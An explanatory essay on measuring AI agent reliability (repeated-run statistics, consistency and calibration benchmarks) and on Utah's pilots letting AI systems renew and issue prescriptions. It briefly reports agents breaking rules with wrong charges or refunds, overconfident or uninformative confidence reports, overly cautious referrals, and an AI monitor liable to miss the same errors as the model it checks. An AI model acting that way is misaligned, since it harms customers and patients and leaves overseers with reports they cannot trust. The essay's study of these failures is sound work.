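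At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 127 million miles of driving would be expected to produce about 1.5 deaths. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicles, has long argued that they haven't driven enough miles to show whether they kill fewer people.

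A badly chosen denominator can make almost any system's results look impressive. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.4 million miles driven with its driver-assistance system on, compared with a national average of one per 0.7 million. People use such systems mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and a human is supposed to supervise. The two figures are also based on different definitions of a crash.

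Averages can hide a fault that all the cars share. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times, in some cases after a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software in December. Later that month, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road at once. Because the cars share software, a mistake about school bus law that would be confined to one human driver is repeated in every car.

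### Eight successes in a row

If a system succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. An office that gives an AI agent eight refunds to process each morning should expect at least one failure on most mornings. If the real refunds are harder than the test cases and the success rate drops to 80%, the chance of a morning without failures falls to 17%.

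The 43% figure assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose instead that there are ten equally common types of refund, and that the system always succeeds on nine of them and always fails on the tenth. Its success rate is still 90%. If the office asks it to repeat one randomly chosen refund eight times, the chance of eight successes is also 90%, because the result depends only on the type. If the office gives it eight refunds drawn independently from all ten types, the chance is 43%. Correlation between repeated attempts therefore makes it more likely that every attempt succeeds for a customer with a single recurring job, but not for one with a mixed workload.

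Real agents fall between these extremes. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, had the two leading agents attempt 20 of its worlds three times each. The correlation between attempts at the same world was 0.45 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.55 for Claude Fable 5.1. With a correlation of 0.5, an average success rate of 90%, and success rates that follow a beta distribution across tasks, the chance of eight successes on the same task is

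0.9/1 × 1.9/2 × 2.9/3 × … × 7.9/8 = 76%.

### Three thousand runs without a failure

A customer who needs a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 wants to know how long a clean record has to be. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 runs without a failure support, with 95% confidence, the claim that a system's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. In general, the number of failure-free runs required is about 3 divided by the claimed failure rate. If one failure occurs, the same claim requires about 4,740 runs, and if two occur, it requires about 6,300.

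Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND did this calculation for cars in 2016. To show that automated cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that cars meet the European target of one death per 10 million hours would require 30 million hours of driving without a death.

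Repeating the same tests provides less evidence than the number of runs suggests. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 tasks ten times each, and failures within a task have a correlation of 0.5. The 3,000 runs then provide only as much evidence as about 545 independent runs (3,000/(1 + 9 × 0.5)). If none of them fail, the evaluator can claim a failure rate below about 1 in 180. If the correlation is perfect, the runs provide only as much evidence as 300 independent ones, and the evaluator can claim only a rate below about 1 in 100. Each software update can also reduce the evidence, because the old miles or runs may no longer describe the new system.

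Even 3,000 independent runs can mislead if the test omits some kinds of task. Suppose a system fails on 1 in 1,000 ordinary tasks and 1 in 20 unusual ones, and unusual tasks make up 2% of its work. Its true failure rate is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 2 in 1,000, but a test with only ordinary tasks will give about half that, however many runs it includes. Aviation examiners stage engine failures to avoid this kind of omission, and can then weight the result by how often engines fail in service.

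Nobody could prove by testing alone that an aircraft meets the most demanding aviation standard. The FAA's target for catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems is about one per billion flight hours. Showing that an aircraft meets it would require 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead test components, analyse how they could fail, and add backups. If a system and its backup each fail on one flight in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both would fail on one flight in a million.

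When a system and its backup share a weakness, they can both fail more often than multiplying their separate failure rates would suggest. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, then ran a million tests on each version. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An AI model checking another model's work may likewise miss the errors the other makes, especially if both learned from similar data.

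### Twelve measures of agent reliability

Neither an average success rate nor a 50% or 80% time horizon shows whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering to measure what such averages leave out. They divided reliability into four groups with twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

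| Group | Measure | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Successes and failures over repeated runs of a task |
| | Mix of actions | How often each kind of action occurs in each run |
| | Order of actions | The sequence of actions in each run |
| | Resources | Variation in cost, time and calls to software |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
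| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tools change, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Wording | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | The match between stated confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success gets higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and result |
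| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur |

An agent's confidence can be well calibrated without discriminating between its successes and failures. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and always claims 70% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. An agent that claims 90% confidence and fails receives a penalty of 0.9², or 0.81, on that task.

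The outcome measure is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs per task, a task scores 1 if all five succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score to measure predictability. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster 1% of the time would still get a high average. Pilot examiners go further and require a pass in every area. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes something similar for financial agents, with minimum results set before testing begins and no composite score.

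### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

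Each agent attempted every task five times, with the setting for random variation at zero where the developer allowed it. The team also reworded each instruction five times, injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, and changed data formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had broken rules, for example by refunding too much or skipping an identity check.

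Over those 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's narrower range of actions makes consistent behaviour easier. Agents from all three companies followed much the same pattern.

The separate measures are more useful than the total. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action, but the order changed between attempts. Most coped well with broken tools, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. Calibration improved substantially, particularly in Claude models, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. On τ-bench, most models' confidence predicted their failures no better than chance. Recent models broke fewer rules,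 but wrong charges or refunds remained the most common violation.

Readers also found a mistake in how the first version of the paper calculated outcome consistency, and the team corrected it. The 30% to 75% range from that version should no longer be quoted as a finding.

### How far the finding can be trusted

Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from the outcome measure. An agent with a 10% chance of success on every task would score 0.64 over many runs. If it improves to 50%, its score falls to zero, and it has to reach 90% to get back to 0.64. A weak model can therefore look consistent because it fails most of the time, which may help explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. The measures are also less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues intend. A well-calibrated agent that succeeds 95% of the time will get a better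 Brier score than one that succeeds half the time, even if neither can tell its successes from its failures.

τ-bench is also a small sample of customer service. With 26 tasks, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points. The study used one scaffold for each benchmark, and Hardy and colleagues found that a model's rank can depend heavily on its scaffold.

The severity scale is lenient by aviation standards. It counts the worst violations as 1 and the mildest as 0.25, so one deleted database weighs as much as four minor slips. Airliner certification rules allow a "major" failure about once in 100,000 hours and a catastrophic one only once in a billion, so a catastrophic failure must be 10,000 times rarer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, proposes adding measures of recoverability and governability for systems that act on the world. Recovery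 matters a great deal in flying, where an examiner may learn more from how a pilot corrects a bad approach than from a good one.

A more basic objection is that models will not need separate measures of reliability once they are accurate enough, because a system that never fails is consistent by definition. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in principle in *New Paper*, a post about the first version of the study. But they think high-stakes work without human supervision would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. Demonstrating 99.999% accuracy would take about 300,000 independent runs without a failure.

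They also admit that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They reject that forecast because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last. Their expectation is a reasonable guess based on experience in engineering, but their data can't confirm it.

### Results from newer models

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied some of the measures to five agents that reproduce the results of scientific papers. The agents were built on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, which is some evidence against reliability being a separate problem from accuracy, though five agents is a very small sample. The agents were badly underconfident, succeeding in 93% of runs but reporting an average confidence of 32.1%. None was better than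 chance at telling which of its answers were wrong.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) collected a larger set of repeated runs in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A simulated customer answered the agent's questions, and a program checked the company's records for missing or unwanted changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If every run had an independent 66.5% chance of succeeding, it would have completed only 0.03% of tasks all 20 times. So its failures are concentrated in particular tasks, which a company could identify and give to people.

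Kimi K3, an open-weight model, succeeded in 57.4% of runs, but it succeeded in all 20 runs on only 17.6% of tasks. It trailed Opus 5 by 9 points on the first measure and by 30 points on the second.

The published standard errors also make it possible to estimate outcome consistency for models that Rabanser and colleagues did not test. For Opus 5, a standard error of 1.91 points over 507 tasks implies that success rates vary between tasks with a variance of about 0.185, which gives

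1 − 4 × (0.665 × 0.335 − 0.185) = 0.85.

The same calculation gives 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in 58.3% of runs, and only 0.63 for GPT-5.4, which succeeded in 65.4%. GPT-5.4 and Opus 5 have almost the same accuracy, so this is good evidence that consistency is worth measuring separately. It also suggests that some newer models are considerably more consistent than their predecessors, at least on this benchmark. These figures can't be compared directly with those from five runs per task, because chance inflates the five-run figures.

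Coding results show why customers may want different models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models five times on each of 100 difficult programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and every time on 9. GPT-6 Astra did so at least once on 36 and every time on 15. A programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best should prefer Opus 5.5. One who has to rely on a single attempt might do better with Astra on some jobs, even though slightly fewer of its runs earned full credit overall (23.4% against 26.6%). The benchmark belongs to Toptal, which supplies freelance engineers. Toptal's team excluded and repeated 27 runs in which Opus 5.5 hit a limit on steps or length, but a customer would probably have counted those as failures.

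On *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of building video games, success rates fell by about 31 points when models had to succeed in all five runs instead of at least one. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.90 between their order on single attempts and on five successes out of five. Accuracy may therefore rank models by reliability fairly well while giving a poor estimate of how reliable each one is.

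Five or even twenty runs in one week can't show how a system will behave the next week. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) gave models 30 engineering problems that each contained a contradiction. In three rounds of testing, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them. In a later round with the ordinary instructions, it rejected 12, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave nearly the same results as before. The researchers could not tell whether the Opus 5 they were using had changed or whether three rounds had understated how much its results vary.

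## Utah's prescribing pilots and proposals to license AI

Professional licensing assumes that the person who passed the test is the one who does the work, which makes it a poor fit for a model whose results may change from one month to the next. In 2026 Utah nevertheless began to let AI systems do work that the law reserves for licensed clinicians, starting with repeat prescriptions and extending to new ones by October. Utah has suspended some of its rules for particular companies, on conditions that resemble parts of a licence, but it has not licensed any of the systems.

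### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah's legislature set up the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox. The office can relax a rule for one company for a limited time, but only if the agency that enforces the rule also signs, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The office made one of these agreements with Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. They signed it in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot on January 6, 2026. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic's AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The original list had 192 products, from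 vitamin E and melatonin to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

A renewal has four steps.

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside checking service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription network. If it finds one with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that are due.
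4. The system applies clinical guidelines to the answers, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

Doctors check less of this work as the pilot goes on. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards. Doctors then review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy was stricter with another company, Legion Health. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before the state allows spot checks.

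Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The system's treatment plans matched the doctors' in 99.2% of cases, and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. Utah officials said the study helped them decide to go ahead, according to Medical Economics (2026). But urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. A patient with a sore throat arrives with a complaint, whereas someone renewing a blood-pressure drug may feel well while their kidneys are getting worse. If case specificity applies to AI systems as it does to doctors, the study is weak evidence about refills. According to KSL, Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told reporters that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

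### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board, which advises the state on doctors' licences, had no part in the decision. Its chair, Alan Smith, said that he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news. KSL dates their letter of protest to March, but the letter is dated April 20. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* reports that members took their complaints to Zach Boyd, the head of the AI office, at the board's March meeting, which may explain the mix-up.

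In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that a doctor must reassess the patient at every refill, because doses need adjusting and new side effects or drug interactions can appear. Without this check, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They invited the board to review the data as it came in. They also pointed out that the board's role is advisory and criticised it for acting outside a public meeting.

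The reply is convincing about the first phase, but the board was worried about renewals without a doctor, which the later phases would allow. The state also wrote that several medical professionals had rigorously reviewed the pilot before launch, but it did not disclose whether they had recommended it.

The two sides also compared the AI with different kinds of care. The board described how a careful doctor handles a refill, while Doctronic pointed out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both descriptions are probably accurate. A patient who would otherwise run out of pills may be better off with a chatbot's questions than with nothing, but that doesn't make the chatbot as good as a careful doctor.

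The state responded to some of the criticism. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) discusses whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's health record before renewing a drug. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the board, mentions improved requirements for health records, outside validation of the company's data and the removal of a drug from the list. KSL later reported that several drugs had been removed, including one for irregular heartbeats.

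### How often doctors agreed

The state then published its first results, which ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* summarises. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the remaining 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 69% of those referrals appropriate and the others too cautious.

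If we assume that a doctor who called a referral too cautious would have renewed the prescription, 100 typical requests look like this:

| | Doctor would renew | Doctor would not renew yet |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 66 | 6 |
| AI referred the patient | 9 | 19 |

The doctor and the AI agreed on 85 of the 100. Two reviewers who chose at random, but renewed as often as these did, would have agreed on 61. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (85 − 61)/(100 − 61), or about 0.62, which is respectable but not outstanding. According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. But if the state counts agreement the same way for both companies, 91% agreement on renewals would be well short of the 98% that Legion has to reach.

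According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, Doctronic had rated the risk in its disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at worst, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a dishonest user might exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

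A more serious limitation of the agreement rate is that the doctors judged each case from the information the AI had collected. Suppose a patient on a blood thinner has black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, and the chatbot fails to find out. The AI recommends renewal, the doctor reads a reassuring record and agrees, and the case counts as a success. The American College of Physicians argued in a letter to the board's chair that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

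In July, the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to KSL. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026, but the state could extend it once by up to a year. It is unclear whether the state did so.

### New prescriptions for acne

Utah went further on October 5, 2026, letting an AI system issue new prescriptions. Nolla Health's app analyses photographs of a patient's face, scores the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels. The pilot covers adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes oral drugs and patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

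Reports conflict on how closely doctors supervise the app. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) says doctors must still review every case, while Entrepreneur's *Utah's Breakout Star Is an AI App That Writes Acne Prescriptions* says the app works "without direct doctor oversight". The main text of the state's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires Nolla to follow the safeguards in an attached proposal, which Nolla can't change without the state's written consent. The main text doesn't require a doctor to approve every prescription for the whole year.

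HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) says doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and review those for the next 400 afterwards, once a week. Then they check at least 10% once a month. Entrepreneur's article gives the same numbers. KLIF's description therefore fits only the early stages, and Entrepreneur's fits the later ones better. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts the second group at about 500 patients, which may be the total for the first two stages. After those stages, most patients will probably use a prescription cream that no doctor has approved for them.

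Acne cream is a sensible place to start because its likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A pilot with 500 patients and no serious injuries would support only the claim that such injuries affect fewer than about 1 in 170 patients, which may be enough evidence for a cream but not for a blood thinner.

The state also changed how it prepared the pilot. Nolla met the licensing board before getting approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Two other companies received agreements at the same time. August AI will renew prescriptions from a list of about 148 drugs, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor exercises for women. Both need written approval before they reduce human oversight. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state has recruited outside evaluators.

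### The parts of a licence for AI

In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, Bressman and colleagues had already proposed a more permanent arrangement. They asked whether states should license clinical AI much as they license doctors, with entry tests, a defined scope of practice, supervision, renewal, discipline and liability rules. Utah's pilots show how difficult each part would be.

Entry tests are the easiest part of licensing to copy and probably the least informative. Bergman's proposal would require a model to score at or above the human median on every Step of the USMLE, and then to work under supervision. This is much stricter than the standard for people, since half of all candidates score below the median and most of them still become doctors. But leading models already do so well on the official sample questions that nearly all of them would presumably pass, so the scheme would have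 to rely mainly on the supervised stage to separate safe systems from unsafe ones. The median also depends on which group of test-takers is used for comparison, and Step 1 results have been reported only as pass or fail since 2022, so the examiners would have to supply a figure they no longer publish.

Scope of practice, the set of tasks a licence allows its holder to perform, matters more for AI than for doctors. A doctor's licence is usually very broad, and the law relies on a dermatologist's judgement not to attempt heart surgery. But a chatbot may answer a question outside its competence as fluently as one within it. Utah therefore limits each system to a list of drugs and excludes certain patients. The company should enforce those limits with ordinary software that blocks unlisted drugs, rather than rely on the model to follow an instruction.

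Bressman's model for supervision is the hospital residency. Utah's slides for the board use the term "digital residency" for one of the state's long-term options. A good residency gives more freedom to a trainee who has earned it. A fixed schedule of 250 patients and then 1,000 could end supervision simply because time has passed, so Legion's minimum agreement rates are an improvement. But a system could still meet them by luck. If doctors would agree with a system 97% of the time in the long run, it has about a 13% chance of exceeding 98% on its first 250 cases.

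Licence renewal and discipline need to change the most for AI. Doctors renew their licences every few years, usually by showing that they have continued their education, but a developer can replace a model several times in that period. After a board reprimands a doctor, the doctor will probably be more careful, but a model changes only if the company changes it, so the board has to penalize the company. Suspending a popular system would leave all its patients without their prescriber on the same day. A regulator may be reluctant to do that, so it should require a backup before a company takes on thousands of patients.

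Both supporters of AI and people who want stricter rules have proposed licensing it. The Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, has written a model law that several state bills follow. Its *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) argues that nurse practitioners and physician assistants also won their place in medicine through supervised practice, and it promises investors certainty about liability, insurance and billing. The comparison is partly fair, but nurse practitioners had already trained as nurses. Critics and companies can both support "licensing AI" but have very different entry requirements in mind.

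A full licence could also be harder to revoke than Utah's present agreements. Under the Doctronic contract, the state can end the arrangement at any time and for any reason. American courts generally don't let a state revoke a professional licence without a fair procedure. This protects a doctor's livelihood, but a regulator may have good reason not to give the same protection to a new and poorly understood product.

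### Regulation as a medical device

Daniel Aaron, a doctor who teaches law at the University of Utah, told KUER that an AI prescriber meets the legal definition of a medical device. In that case the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should examine it. Doctronic's executives instead regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't tell KSL whether they had asked for the FDA's permission.

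In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an autonomous program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist. In a trial of 900 patients, it correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. The company had to produce this evidence on the intended task before selling the product, whereas Doctronic collected its evidence on prescription renewals after launch.

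Device regulation has other advantages. One assessment applies in every state, manufacturers must report serious injuries, and the agency can have a faulty product removed from the market. Fifty medical boards would struggle to hire enough people who can evaluate software.

The FDA's device review is poorly suited to a general chatbot, however, because a device has a stated intended use. An eye program does one thing, while a language model can discuss any illness a patient mentions. In July 2026, the FDA said that it had not authorised any AI chatbot, and it has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach. A federal project may test how well the usual process can handle broader systems. ARPA-H, an agency that funds medical research, is paying teams to build an AI system for heart patients and submit it to the FDA within 24 months. A second AI system will monitor the first for unsafe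 recommendations, though both may miss the same errors.

Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act in January 2025, after an earlier attempt in 2023. Under the bill, an AI system could count as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill has few details about supervision or liability, but its division of labour is sensible, since the FDA could examine the system itself while states decide what it may do and monitor how it performs. Utah's "digital residency" option divides the work the same way, with the FDA evaluating the system and the state then handling monitoring and enforcement.

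### Many copies of one practitioner

A licence belongs to one person with a continuous record. If a doctor moves from Utah to Texas, the new board can look up past discipline and malpractice payments. An AI product can change while keeping its name. Doctronic could run on one model in January and another in June, with new instructions and access to new records, so its January results might be poor evidence of how it performs in June. Thousands of copies of the same version can also treat patients at once.

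Suppose 1,000 doctors each see ten patients who take a particular pair of drugs, and each doctor has a 1% chance of not knowing that the pair is dangerous. On average, ten doctors make the mistake and 100 patients are affected. Now suppose one AI system sees all 10,000 patients and has the same 1% chance of not knowing this. The expected number of patients affected is still 100, but there is a 99% chance that nobody is affected and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are.

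Using many copies of one AI system also has advantages. Reviewers can pool evidence from every patient, so they may learn more about the system in a week than about a doctor in a career. When engineers fix a mistake, they can fix it in every copy. A thorough assessment also costs less per patient. A $5 million trial would be far too expensive for licensing one doctor, but for a system with a million patients it comes to $5 each.

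Aviation regulators license pilots individually but certify aircraft by design, so one approval covers every copy. In this respect an AI system is more like an aircraft than a pilot. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an update can make an assessment out of date. Boeing's original safety analysis assumed that a new flight-control system could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. The company later raised this to 2.5 degrees, and many of the officials who had relied on the analysis did not know about the change. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, and in March 2019 regulators grounded the whole fleet.

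A licence for AI would therefore have to name a particular version of the system, including its tools and instructions. Some events should lead to a new assessment:

- the company replaces or retrains the underlying model;
- the system gains a new power, such as ordering blood tests;
- the company adds drugs or a new kind of patient;
- medical guidelines change, or a drug gets a new safety warning;
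- the system's behaviour shifts, for example if its referral rate halves although its patients have not changed.

Some changes can be tested without another 1,250 supervised patients. The company can first run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 stored cases. Suppose the new version corrects 25 of the old one's mistakes and makes 20 new ones. The net gain of five could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about √45, or 6.7. The 20 new mistakes deserve more attention than the net gain, because one of them may be dangerous. But if the new version asks patients different questions, the stored cases won't contain their answers, so the new version should go back to supervised use.

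The FDA already lets a manufacturer describe in advance what it plans to change and which tests each new version must pass. The manufacturer needn't apply again if it stays within the plan. This would work for AI prescribers if the company controls its model. A company that rents a model from another developer would also need a contract that prevents unannounced changes.

### Who answers for a wrong prescription

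A prescription normally identifies the person responsible for it. Nolla's prescriptions carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them. Under Doctronic's agreement, the state won't discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as they don't deal directly with the patient. Punishing someone for a decision they never made would be unfair, but the name then gives patients a misleading idea of who is accountable.

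The company is the remaining party that could be held responsible. Doctronic's agreement preserves an injured patient's right to sue, and the company has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Nolla's agreement goes further and forbids Nolla from limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service. These are good rules, but a court will still have to decide what counts as negligence by software. The system may have followed its guidelines correctly even though the guidelines, the questions or the model behind them were at fault.

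Shared errors also increase the insurance a company needs. American doctors commonly carry cover of about $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. If one faulty update injured 2,000 patients and each was owed $50,000, the company would owe $100 million, which a start-up with a doctor's policy could not pay. A licence should therefore require cover that grows with the number of patients.

### What supervised use can find

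Supervised use can reveal problems that an examination leaves out, such as patients who forget a medicine, misunderstand a question or photograph the wrong bottle. Pharmacists may notice a pattern of odd renewals. The company can see whether patients give up halfway and whether the system refers the right people to a doctor.

Doctors who only read the AI's notes will miss some of the errors in its interviews. In a better design, a doctor would interview a random sample of patients again without seeing the AI's notes or recommendation. If the doctor learned of a bleeding ulcer that the AI had missed, this would expose a fault in the AI's interview that a review of the records could not. Repeat interviews would cost more, but a state could afford them for 50 of the first 250 patients.

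Supervisors need testing too, because a doctor who approves hundreds of correct renewals in a row may stop reading closely. The state could add 20 deliberately wrong renewals to the queue, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching a pharmacy. If the doctors catch 15, they are finding about three quarters of such errors, and the true number of errors is probably about a third higher than they report.

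Spot checks often miss rare errors. Suppose a system issues 2,000 renewals a month and two of them are seriously wrong. A 5% sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, so reviewers would take about ten months on average to see their first error. They would do better to check risky cases more often, such as older patients on blood thinners, and keep a small random sample of the rest.

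Some harm won't appear in a prescription record. A 90-day renewal can look reasonable when it is issued and still contribute to a hospital admission two months later. To detect such harm, the state would have to follow the patients and compare them with similar people who asked for a renewal in the usual way. Ideally, it would assign patients to the two routes at random. The study could also measure whether fewer people ran out of their medicine, which was the main benefit Doctronic promised.
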